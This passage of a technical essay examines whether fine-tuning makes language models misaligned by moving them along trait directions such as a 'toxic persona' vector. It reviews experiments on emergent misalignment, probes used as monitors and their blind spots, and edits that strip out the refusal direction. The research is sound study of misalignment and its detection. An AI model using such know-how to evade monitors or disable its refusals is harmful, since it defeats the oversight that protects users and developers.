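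The experiment supports the claim that both weights and activations reveal the training objective, at least for one model and one training method. It doesn't support the claim about blind spots. Two monitors share a blind spot if a fine-tune that escapes one also escapes the other, but both monitors separated the objectives perfectly, so there were no errors to compare. The weight classifier did fail a different test. After training on preference-trained adapters, it rated every adapter with inserted activation differences as less changed than every preference-trained one. Paul reports no such test for the activation probes, and the adapters with inserted differences produced only incoherent text, so the failure may be due more to those adapters than to the classifier.

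A cosine ignores the size of an update, and one of Paul's exploratory results suggests that this discards useful information. Among the adapters with inverted harmlessness, the overall size of the update predicted harmful compliance with a rank correlation of about 0.99, although size mostly tracked the number of training steps.

### Noise shrinks a real cosine

Suppose the true trait direction is $a$ but a researcher only has an estimate $\hat{a} = a + e$, where $e$ is noise. In high dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to $a$ and to any other vector of interest. It therefore adds to the length of the estimate without adding to its dot products. The cosine between the estimate and the truth is

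$$r_a = \frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \|e\|^2}},$$

which we can call the reliability of the estimate. If the other vector $b$ also has noise, independent of the first, then

$$\cos(\hat{a}, \hat{b}) \approx r_a\, r_b \cos(a, b).$$

For example, suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and the mean activations for texts with and without the trait are 6 apart. With 100 texts per class, the squared length of the noise in the difference of means is $4096 \times 2/100 \approx 82$, so the reliability is $6/\sqrt{36 + 82} \approx 0.55$. An update exactly along the true direction would have a measured cosine of 0.55, and an update with a true cosine of 0.05 would have a measured cosine of 0.028, which is within two standard deviations of zero. With 1,000 texts per class, the reliability would be 0.90.

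One can measure reliability by estimating the same vector twice from independent data, because the expected cosine between the two estimates is about $r^2$. Drake and Eberstadt had 38 to 177 misaligned answers per dataset and found a split-half reliability of about 0.98 for their directions, so noise from the limited number of answers hardly affected their cosines. The variation between training seeds matters more. If the aim is to estimate a direction common to all seeds, the cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between seeds imply that $r$ is roughly 0.9, and collecting more answers from a single model would not raise it.

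Weight updates vary between runs as well. Kawamoto and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for seven CLIP models, which classify images, on eight tasks with three seeds each. Adapters that differed only in seed had an average cosine of 0.42 with each other, far above the roughly 0.0003 for random updates of the same size. If we treat the differences between runs as noise, even a direction that perfectly matched what the runs had in common would have a cosine of only about 0.65 with any single update. This figure may be different for language models.

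Rounding can also bring the cosine near zero. If two checkpoints were saved at low precision, rounding may have erased small changes, so subtracting one from the other may recover little of the real update. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) recommends checking that low-precision training or storage did not erase the update.

### A small cosine can go with a large change in score

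Take a cosine of 0.03 between a drift and a probe's direction in 4,096 dimensions. This is 1.9 standard deviations from zero, so a conventional test would not reject chance. But if the drift has a length of 100 and the probe's weight vector has length 1, the average score rises by 3. Suppose texts with and without the trait score 6 apart on average, and the monitor's threshold is halfway between. The average ordinary text now scores exactly at the threshold, so the monitor will flag about half of all ordinary texts. (These numbers are invented.)

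The probe's score can rise even if the drift aligns with this direction no more than with a random one, which is what the test checks. That may well be the case, since a large unspecific drift can set off a probe. The measured rise in the score holds whatever the test's result. To move the average across the whole gap, the drift needs a cosine equal to the gap divided by the drift's length. That cosine is 0.06 in this example but would be 0.6 if the drift had length 10, so no single cutoff for a "negligible" cosine makes sense.

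A cosine can also be clearly different from zero without being informative about the trait. In Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning runs on insecure code, the drift's cosine with the persona direction averaged −0.073. In a stream of 5,120 dimensions, that is about five times the standard deviation expected by chance, but fine-tuning on secure code had nearly the same effect.

### Different coordinates give different cosines

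Dimensions with high variance can dominate a cosine. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of 0.80 between the persona directions in the base and instruction-tuned models. After whitening, it fell to 0.31, and it stayed at 0.31 to 0.32 when they varied the details of the whitening. The two models share part of the direction, but most of the apparent agreement came from dimensions where activations vary a lot.

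Whitening can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The vectors $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, 3)$ have a cosine of 0. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives $(0.3, 3)$ and $(-0.3, 3)$, with a cosine of 0.98. Measured in standard deviations, the vectors are almost the same, and their small difference in the first dimension is what made the original cosine 0.

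Unequal variance changes the chance level too. For two random vectors with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as the activations, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} \Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when the variances are all equal, but it can be far smaller when a few dimensions hold most of the variance. With 4,096 dimensions but an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 100, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.016.

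The change in a probe's score doesn't have this problem. Rescaling the activations changes the drift $\Delta$ and the weight vector $w$ in opposite ways, so $w \cdot \Delta$ stays the same. This is a good reason to report the change in score along with any cosine.

The choice of coordinates is an even bigger problem when the vectors come from different models. In the CLIP experiments, adapters trained on the same task for different models had an average cosine of about 0.0002, even though they raised their own models' accuracy from about 60% to 90% on average. Kawamoto and colleagues attribute the low cosines to the same symmetry of attention heads. They argue that nothing ties the coordinates inside one model's heads to those inside another's, so pretraining leaves each model with its own arbitrary orientation. If the orientations were random, the squared cosine should average $1.17 \times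 10^{-6}$, and they measured $1.28 \times 10^{-6}$.

Separately trained models need not share coordinates, so a near-zero cosine between an update to one and a trait direction from another is no evidence that the update is unrelated to the trait. Fine-tunes of the same parent mostly inherit its coordinates, so mismatched coordinates would not explain a near-zero cosine between them, as long as both vectors are in the same space.

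### Directions that align by construction

It is also easy to get a large cosine that means nothing. Let $U$ be the drift of a model fine-tuned on unsafe data and $N$ the drift of one fine-tuned on neutral data. To isolate the effect of the unsafe data, a researcher might define the "unsafe direction" as $U - N$ and then check whether the first model moved along it. If $U$ and $N$ are perpendicular and equally long, the result is

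$$\cos(U - N,\, U) = \frac{\|U\|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\|U\|^2} \approx 0.71.$$

The cosine with $N$ is −0.71. Two random vectors would give the same figures, so they aren't evidence that unsafe training pushes the model strongly towards the direction and neutral training pushes it away. If $U$ and $N$ are equally long and have a cosine of $c$, both figures have magnitude $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, which is 0.5 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.22 for $c = 0.9$. The figures depend only on the lengths of the two drifts and the angle between them.

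Using a different training run for the test only partly helps. Suppose the drift from a second run on the unsafe data has a cosine of 0.8 with $U$ and is perpendicular to $N$. Its cosine with $U - N$ is then 0.57. This is evidence that the unsafe data have a repeatable effect, but the effect might be on the length or format of answers. Connecting the direction with a trait requires estimating the direction from examples of the trait or showing that steering along it changes behaviour.

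Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction is less circular than $U - N$, even though they took it from some of the models they tested. They subtracted aligned answers from misaligned ones, so any shift the fine-tune added equally to all answers cancels out.

### Reporting a null result

A paper that reports a cosine near zero should give an interval for it over several training runs. A narrow interval around zero shows that any alignment is small, while a wide one shows only that the experiment could not detect it. Running the same code on an update with a known alignment is also a useful check. For example, the edit that Glass and colleagues used to remove the refusal direction should have a share of exactly 1, and any other result would mean that the code compares the wrong vectors.

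The cosine also needs a baseline computed by the same procedure, with the same number of comparisons if a paper reports a maximum. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* recommends using a random matrix of the same shape as the baseline for measures of an update's rank, and the same advice applies to cosines. It also recommends a comparison with a fine-tune that has no alignment content. In its experiments, preference training produced updates with the same shape and directions even when half of the preferences were swapped, so a random matrix alone would have been a poor control.

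Finally, the paper should give the average change in the probe's score as a fraction of the gap in score between texts with and without the trait. If the change is 2% of the gap, the fine-tune hardly affected the average score, whatever the cosine is. If it is 50%, calling the result null would be misleading.

The secure-code LoRA runs of Drake and Eberstadt come close to this standard. Over five seeds, the instruction-tuned model moved along the persona direction by 0.4 ± 1.2 units after training on secure code and by 7.9 ± 1.2 after training on insecure code. If the 1.2 is a standard deviation across seeds, the 95% interval for secure code is about −1.1 to 1.9. That interval rules out an average shift larger than about a quarter of the insecure-code shift, which is much more informative than a cosine near zero.

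## The case that fine-tuning moves a model along trait directions

Training on insecure code with LoRA moved Qwen2.5-32B clearly along the persona direction, and training on secure code did not. One explanation is that the model already had a direction for malicious characters before fine-tuning, and that moving along it was an easy way to fit the insecure code. If so, pushing the original model along this direction should also produce the trait, and fine-tuning that can't move the model along it should mostly fail to produce the trait. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the results mostly support them.

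### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call trait directions found by difference of means "persona vectors". A fine-tune's shift along such a vector is the vector's dot product with the drift, as in the activation test. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues use the vectors to control fine-tuning in two ways. They screen training data by its projection onto the vector, and they add the vector to the activations during training to keep the model from acquiring the trait. The second method is called preventative steering.

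Adding a malice vector during training can prevent the model from becoming malicious. Suppose the training examples are easiest to predict when the activations are 5 units further along $d$. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply those 5 units. If the researcher instead adds $5d$ throughout training, that change to the weights would no longer improve the predictions. When the researcher stops adding the vector after training, the model is back at its original position along $d$.

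This method's success is evidence that moving along $d$ can replace whatever training would have done. It doesn't show that the weight update would have pointed along $d$, because the added vector could just as well remove the need for a weight change that produces the trait indirectly. By the same reasoning, subtracting the vector during training should make the trait worse, and it did when Drake and Eberstadt tried this with bad medical advice.

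### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for trait directions without choosing the trait in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 2.1 million components, or latents, each with its own direction in activation space. They built it from pretraining text, so it should mostly contain concepts that the model had before fine-tuning.

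They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single domain, such as health, law or car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per domain. Every dataset caused broad misalignment. On 44 prompts, they measured how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases as candidates. They steered the original model with each candidate and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

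The most effective latent, "toxic persona", had the tenth-largest rise in activation of the 2.1 million. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The latent was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined. Its average rise also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even when measured on a single prompt.

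These latents were selected because they rose, so the rise itself is weak evidence. With 2.1 million latents, some will rise a lot after any fine-tuning. The steering results are much stronger evidence, because selecting a latent for its rise doesn't guarantee that it will control behaviour in both directions. Many datasets also led to the same latent, which is notable.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The training used only a score for each answer, with no examples of bad answers, but the model still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the trained models.

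More than one direction is relevant, though. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message, and seems to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the latents that best repaired these models did little to misalign the original model when subtracted, so losing the helpful manner isn't simply the same change as gaining the toxic one.

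A fine-tuned model's drift could be entirely along trait directions and still have only a modest cosine with any one of them. If the drift consisted only of equal movements along ten perpendicular trait directions, its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32.

### Holding the features down during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether a model can become misaligned when training penalises it for using these features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to give bad financial advice, which also made it broadly misaligned. They then picked 20 latents at layer 20 of 32, using much the same steps as Wang and colleagues. A latent qualified only if steering with it could both make the original model misaligned and repair the misaligned one.

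Finally, they trained the original model again with an additional penalty. Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^0$ its activation in the original model on the same text. With $K^+$ the latents that had risen in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that had fallen, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right].$$

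Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction, so training can still change the model in every other way, including teaching it to give bad financial advice.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to a separate set of general questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and to 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, although 12% of the answers were incoherent at the higher strength. Freezing the layers after layer 20 largely avoided the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%. Penalizing the 20 latents from financial advice also reduced misalignment with other training data. The reduction averaged 93% over six domains at $\lambda = 13{,}000$ and reached about 95% at the best settings of the main experiment. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the models' tendency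 to give the bad advice they were trained on fell by only about 4%.

Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only for how much they had shifted, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. Shuffling the signs, so that the penalty sometimes applied to the wrong direction of movement, weakened the effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report a better trade-off between safety and learning the task than they got with preventative steering, though researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

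This is probably the best evidence that movement along trait directions is part of how fine-tuning causes misalignment. But the movement isn't necessary. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so getting around the penalty did not require changes to those layers.

To locate the change, they replaced activations in the newly misaligned model with those of the original model. Replacing only the layer-20 activations while the model wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment, so its cause was already present at that layer. They searched layer 20 again and found new latents that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower. The misalignment therefore seems to have come through other directions in the same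 layer. This can be described as movement along trait directions only if the set of trait directions grows each time another one is found.

### The geometry in Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of a fine-tune's total change lies along a trait direction, which can't be determined from the activations of a few latents. They did this for both the weights and the activations. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests, with either insecure or secure answers, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All eight models used the same prompt format and one pass over the data. LoRA had rank 32 and changed every linear layer. They tested for broad misalignment with eight questions unrelated to code, sampling at least 800 answers per model.

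| Method and starting model | Enrichment, insecure code | Enrichment, secure code | Drift cosine, insecure code | Drift cosine, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, base | 3.15 | 1.37 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| LoRA, instruction-tuned | 3.68 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning, base | 1.32 | 1.28 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning, instruction-tuned | 1.43 | 1.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The enrichments combine results from four training seeds, while the cosines come from one. LoRA on insecure code is the only combination of training method and dataset that stands out on both measures, and the only one that made the models broadly misaligned at rates clearly above the secure-code control.

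The enrichments are less impressive when expressed as shares of the update. If they are amplitudes, as seems likely, 3.68 means that the persona direction accounts for $3.68^2/5120$, or about 0.26%, of the update's squared size. The share is about 0.06% for LoRA on secure code and about 0.04% for full fine-tuning on either dataset. Drake and Eberstadt describe the insecure-code update as concentrated on the persona direction, but this is true only relative to chance, since more than 99% of the update lies in other directions.

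Drift cosines give a similar picture. The highest, 0.17, came from LoRA with rank 1 on the instruction-tuned model. The fraction of the squared drift along the persona direction is

$$0.17^2 \approx 0.029,$$

or about 3%. A random direction in 5,120 dimensions would on average hold about 0.02%, so this is almost 150 times the chance level. The cosine itself is about 12 times the standard deviation expected for random directions. Random directions are a lenient baseline, so the secure-code models are a better comparison. With rank 32, their cosine was practically zero. The direction is evidently not one that LoRA on code moves along by default.

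For the rank-32 model, much of the other 97% was drift back towards the base model. Its cosine of −0.75 corresponds to about 56% of the squared drift. Only about 1.3% was movement along the persona direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the direction back to the base model. But the secure-code and full fine-tuning models moved back just as far in proportion, and they hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so this movement is not enough to make a model misaligned. Movement along the persona direction appeared only in the models that became misaligned, which suggests that a tiny part of the total change can still be the part that matters for a trait.

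Changing the LoRA rank also links the cosine to behaviour:

| Training on insecure code | Drift cosine | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The rank-32 rate differs from the 3.4% given earlier for LoRA because these figures come from a separate series with one run per rank. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an update with few degrees of freedom can't build a specialised mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses the persona that the model already has, whereas a higher-rank update can build one. The rate of insecure code rose from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64, though not steadily.

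A model with a larger cosine doesn't always give more misaligned answers. After rank-32 LoRA fine-tuning, the base model had a larger cosine than the instruction-tuned model (0.15 against 0.11) but gave misaligned answers about half as often. The same movement along a trait direction presumably causes more misbehaviour in some models than in others.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested why training would push a model towards the persona. They added the persona direction to the activations of the instruction-tuned model and measured how the training loss changed. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving towards the persona makes insecure code easier to predict. The direct account depends on such a slope, because gradient descent follows it. But the slope for secure code was also negative, at −0.37, and LoRA on secure code did not move the model along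 the persona direction, so a favourable slope at the start of training is not sufficient to cause that movement.

### Transplanting and ablating the persona

If fine-tuning works by moving the model along the persona direction, adding that direction without fine-tuning should have a similar effect. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the direction in one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. Averaged over three seeds, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. In the first run, a sentiment direction of the same length produced only 0.38% misaligned answers, so the effect seems specific to the persona.

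The effect is small, though, at about 17 additional misaligned answers per thousand. The average also leaves out a fourth seed, whose fine-tuned model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to estimate a direction. Leaving it out was reasonable, but it means the average describes only seeds where the fine-tuning worked. In a separate test, adding the direction was enough to make the base model misaligned, but it did not have that effect on two instruction-tuned models.

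The ablation tests whether removing the direction also removes the trait. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 21% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Ablating the persona direction in the most effective group of layers reduced this to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Ablating the persona direction in all layers reduced it to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

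Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a direction from models trained on insecure code, but ablated a different one, which they had estimated from the bad-medical model's own answers. When they ablated the insecure-code direction in the bad-medical model, misalignment did not fall. The two directions overlap only partly, with a cosine of 0.27 after whitening. The experiments support the claim that each kind of data has a direction that contributes to misalignment, and that these directions have something in common, but not that a single direction is both sufficient and necessary.

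A third experiment is closer to BLOCK-EM. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code, then evaluated the model without the ablation. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% after the same treatment with a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, at a rate of 8.0% compared with 10.4%. Each condition was run only once, but the results fit the idea that the model uses the persona because it makes the narrow task easier to learn, and can learn the task without it.

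### How far the Qwen results can be trusted

The persona direction came from the insecure-code LoRA models, so some of their alignment with it could be circular. Drake and Eberstadt found the same movement in all five LoRA seeds. If the direction came from only one seed, the other four would be independent tests, and their results would largely rule out circularity. But Drake and Eberstadt say the direction came from the LoRA "checkpoints", in the plural, so it isn't clear how many of the seeds are independent of it.

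Two findings make complete circularity unlikely. First, a classifier could already distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones in the base model, before the fine-tuning. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random misaligned answer above a random aligned one, was about 0.89, and it dropped to chance when Drake and Eberstadt shuffled the labels. Second, the transplant worked in models other than the one that supplied the direction. Neither result would be likely if the direction only reflected the peculiarities of one fine-tune.

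A bigger problem with the weight evidence is that every enrichment in the table is above 1, including those for secure code, so some of the excess has nothing to do with misalignment. LoRA's enrichment of 3.68 should therefore be compared with 1.71, a ratio of about 2.2, rather than with 1. Full fine-tuning has an enrichment of about 1.4 even though it moved the instruction-tuned model away from the persona, which is possible because enrichment has no sign.

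Secure code controls for the effects of the training recipe, but not for the possibility that insecure code also affects unrelated traits. A sentiment direction can control for that, and Drake and Eberstadt tried one on the models trained on bad medical advice. The update's projections on the misalignment and sentiment directions were 2.40 and 2.00 for the instruction-tuned model, and 2.16 and 2.01 for the base model. They consider this test confounded and rely instead on activations, where the misalignment direction stood out much more. These models gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, far more often than the LoRA models trained on insecure code, but their weight updates projected only slightly more onto the misalignment direction than onto the unrelated sentiment direction. This would be surprising if every misaligned fine-tune's weight update pointed directly along its trait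 direction.

These results also come from one model family, and mostly one size. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank, with no peak at low ranks. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, but the difference in broad misalignment was only borderline, at 1.7% compared with 0.5%. GPT-4o becomes misaligned under full fine-tuning on insecure code, but Qwen2.5-32B did not. LoRA may move the model towards the persona, and full fine-tuning away from it, only in Qwen2.5-32B.

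### Trait directions made of weights

One can also define a trait direction in the space of weights, an approach known as weight arithmetic. Take two fine-tunes of the same parent, one on data that show the trait and one on matched data that do not, and let $\theta_T$ and $\theta_N$ be all of their weights. The trait direction is

$$\tau = \theta_T - \theta_N.$$

The subtraction largely cancels the effects of the shared training recipe. Adding a multiple of $\tau$ to a model's weights is the counterpart of steering. For a new fine-tune with total update $\delta$, one can compute $\cos(\delta, \tau)$ across all the weights. This cosine has a sign, and it doesn't require choosing between left and right singular vectors, because $\delta$ and $\tau$ both have one entry for each of the model's weights.

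Suppose, for illustration, that every fine-tune contains a common component $c$ of length 3 and its own noise of length 3, and that harmful ones also contain a trait component $t$ of length 1, all perpendicular. If the noise in $\tau$ averages out over many pairs of fine-tunes, then $\tau = t$. A new harmful fine-tune then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{9 + 9 + 1} \approx 0.23$ with $\tau$, and a harmless one has a cosine of about 0. Over billions of weights, 0.23 would be thousands of standard deviations above chance. If $\tau$ were computed from a single pair, the noise would not average out, and the harmful fine-tune's cosine would be only about 0.05.

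An update can resemble other harmful updates without writing anything along a probe's direction, because its trait component $t$ can consist entirely of changes to query and key matrices. A high cosine in weight space would therefore show that fine-tunes acquire a trait through similar changes, but not that those changes are direct writes. The cosine could also be high because of a shared topic or answer format if the matched data differ from the harmful data in more than the trait.

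### When one constant vector is enough

Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, whereas a weight update can add a different vector for each. If fine-tuning really amounts to movement along a direction, most of its effect should survive when the update is forced to behave like steering. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this on 18 language models from seven families. For an updated matrix with input $z(x)$ and average input $\mu$, they split what the update adds into

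$$\Delta W z(x) = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W\,(z(x) - \mu).$$

The first term, unlike the second, is the same for every input. Projecting it onto a probe's weight vector gives the direct write.

Researchers trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on a range of tasks and behaviours, including four traits that each involve answering in a certain language, persona or format. Replacing every adapter's output with its constant term, a single vector per matrix, kept 88% of the gain on the traits. Keeping only the part that varies with the input kept 33%. (The two can add up to more than 100% because either part alone may be enough to trigger some of the behaviour.) So LoRA can produce a trait largely by adding one constant vector per matrix, at least for traits like these. None of the four was similar to malice, and the model might need to respond to its input more when the trait is subtle.

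Across all nine behaviours tested, the constant term also made up 89% of the squared size of what the adapters added. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations have a large average, so even a random matrix tends to push every input in a similar direction. With random LoRA weights, the changes to the hidden states had an average cosine of 0.66 with their own mean, compared with 0.84 for trained adapters. The more important evidence is that the constant term kept most of the gain.

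The constant term does not come only from restricting updates to low rank. When Gröger and colleagues trained unrestricted updates to the same matrices, the constant term made up 95% of the squared size. But it kept only 69% of the gain on traits, so these models relied somewhat more on the varying part.

They also trained a constant vector for each layer, without LoRA. These vectors did as well as LoRA on the tasks. For the behaviours, their average cosine with the constant part of LoRA's effect was 0.53, compared with 0.07 for random LoRA weights. The two training methods therefore produced related directions, which is good evidence for the general idea that fine-tuning moves a model in a consistent direction.

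But that direction need not match the probe's. Training optimizes the shift so that later layers produce the right answers, while a probe's weight vector only has to separate examples. In the extreme case, a shift $b$ could be perpendicular to the weight vector $w$ of a probe at the same layer and still cause the trait, because $w \cdot b = 0$ doesn't determine how later layers respond to $b$. For example, the shift might make the model follow a style instruction more closely, while the style itself appears only in later layers.

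Difference-of-means directions don't seem to match the trained shifts well either. Gröger and colleagues compared the shifts with three kinds of steering vector extracted from activations, including a difference of means. On the traits, the trained shifts produced the target behaviour 45% of the time, while the best of the extracted vectors produced it 20% of the time. If the extracted vectors had pointed in the same directions as the shifts, tuning their strength should have closed most of this gap.

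Shifts in different directions can also produce similar gains. Gröger and colleagues rotated trained shifts away from their original directions and found that a typical shift kept at least 90% of its gain up to 34 degrees and half of it up to 50 degrees. If two vectors are each rotated 50 degrees from the trained shift, in directions perpendicular to each other, their cosine is $\cos^2 50° \approx 0.41$, even though each would keep about half of the gain. Even if the probe's direction worked, training could settle on another, and the cosine between the two would understate how similar their effects are.

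## The case that fine-tuning changes behaviour by other routes

If several directions can produce the same behaviour, fine-tuning won't necessarily use the one a researcher tests. The update might affect that direction only through layers that training didn't change, or the behaviour might come from other directions. Near-zero cosines like Paul's can't distinguish these possibilities. A more informative experiment is to delete a direction from the weights, train the model further, and see whether the behaviour returns and whether the deleted weights return with it.

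### Training models after editing out refusal

Glass and colleagues ran this experiment on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in one copy of each model. In another copy, they strengthened a direction for brief answers by replacing each writing matrix $W$ with $W + a\,dd^\top W$, choosing the strength $a$ separately for each layer.

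They then trained all the weights of the edited models in one of two ways, neither of which was meant to undo the edits. Supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 of the examples used. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

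The refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts were:

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, while reinforcement learning undid only 2%. The 69% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the same supervised training raised the average refusal rate of unedited models from 0.90 to 0.94. The edited models recovered about 63% of the gap when measured against 0.94. SOLAR seems to have recovered completely, but its unedited copy reached 0.79 after the same training.

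Glass and colleagues warn against comparing supervised training with reinforcement learning, since the data and settings differed. For instance, the learning rate for reinforcement learning was a tenth of the supervised one, and the resulting change along the refusal direction was about a third as large.

The brevity edit lasted better. Supervised training undid 27% of its effect on average, but the three Llama models kept the whole effect, while SOLAR's average answer went from 127 tokens to 72 after the edit and back to 128 after training. SOLAR looks like the clearest case of recovery by another route, because no brevity run restored more than 0.1% of the edit. However, Glass and colleagues don't report how supervised training affects the length of an unedited model's answers, so SOLAR's may have grown longer for reasons unrelated to the edit.

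### How much of the edit came back

Let $W_{\text{orig}}$ be a writing matrix before the edit, $W_{\text{steer}}$ the same matrix after it, and $W_{\text{ft}}$ the matrix after further training. Glass and colleagues measure recovery in the weights with

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{steer}}\|},$$

which is 0 if the weights along $d$ are as strong as the edit left them and 1 if they have regained their original strength. For refusal after supervised training, $\rho$ averaged 1.0% and never exceeded 1.9%. So about 69% of the behaviour came back with about 1% of the weights.

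Across all 20 runs, the correlation between behavioural and weight recovery was 0.23 (p = 0.32). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.24 to 0.61. The run with the highest behavioural recovery, SOLAR's refusal run after supervised training, also had the largest reversal of the edit (0.79%). The much stronger evidence is that $\rho$ stayed tiny even where the behaviour recovered almost completely.

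Glass and colleagues also report a mean cosine of 0.071, which is easy to misread as the cosine between the update and the refusal direction. With $U = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{steer}}$ as the fine-tuning update, it is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(d^\top U) \cdot (d^\top W_{\text{orig}})}{\|d^\top U\|\,\|d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\|}.$$

$d^\top W_{\text{orig}}$ and $d^\top U$ each have one entry for each input dimension of the matrix. The first shows which inputs originally made the matrix write along $d$, and the second shows which inputs make the update write along $d$. Their cosine is high if these are the same inputs, but it doesn't measure how much of the update lies along $d$. For example, if $U = dq^\top$ for some vector $q$ perpendicular to $d^\top W_{\text{orig}}$, every column of the update is a multiple of $d$, but the cosine is 0.

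The 0.071 is an average over six runs, covering three Llama models each trained in two ways. These matrices have thousands of input dimensions, so the cosine between random patterns would have a standard deviation below 0.02. The updates may therefore have rebuilt the old pattern slightly more than chance would predict.

The update is unusually large along the refusal and brevity directions. Glass and colleagues divided the update's size along each direction by the size of the original weights along that direction. The result averaged 1.21% for the edited directions and 0.55% for random ones, and the ratio between the two, calculated within each run, averaged 2.9. But a higher ratio didn't mean a larger change in behaviour. For refusal, the ratio was 2.5 after supervised training and 4.1 after reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning restored hardly any refusals.

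They also state that about 93% of the update along $d$ points away from the pattern that would undo the edit. This figure seems to be $1 - 0.071$, which isn't a meaningful share, because cosines have to be squared before they can be subtracted from 1. In squared norm, the perpendicular part is

$$1 - 0.071^2 \approx 0.995,$$

or 99.5%. The correction makes their point stronger.

A different problem makes the low weight recovery less surprising. In the Llama models the edit removed $d$ completely, so $d^\top W_{\text{steer}} = 0$ and

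$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top U\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\|}.$$

For these models, $\rho$ measures the size of the update along $d$, regardless of its pattern. The small $\rho$ must therefore reflect the update's size, not the near-perpendicular pattern to which Glass and colleagues attribute it. The update cancels a fraction $\rho\cos\theta$ of the edit, so even if its pattern had matched the old one perfectly, it would have cancelled less than 2% of the edit.

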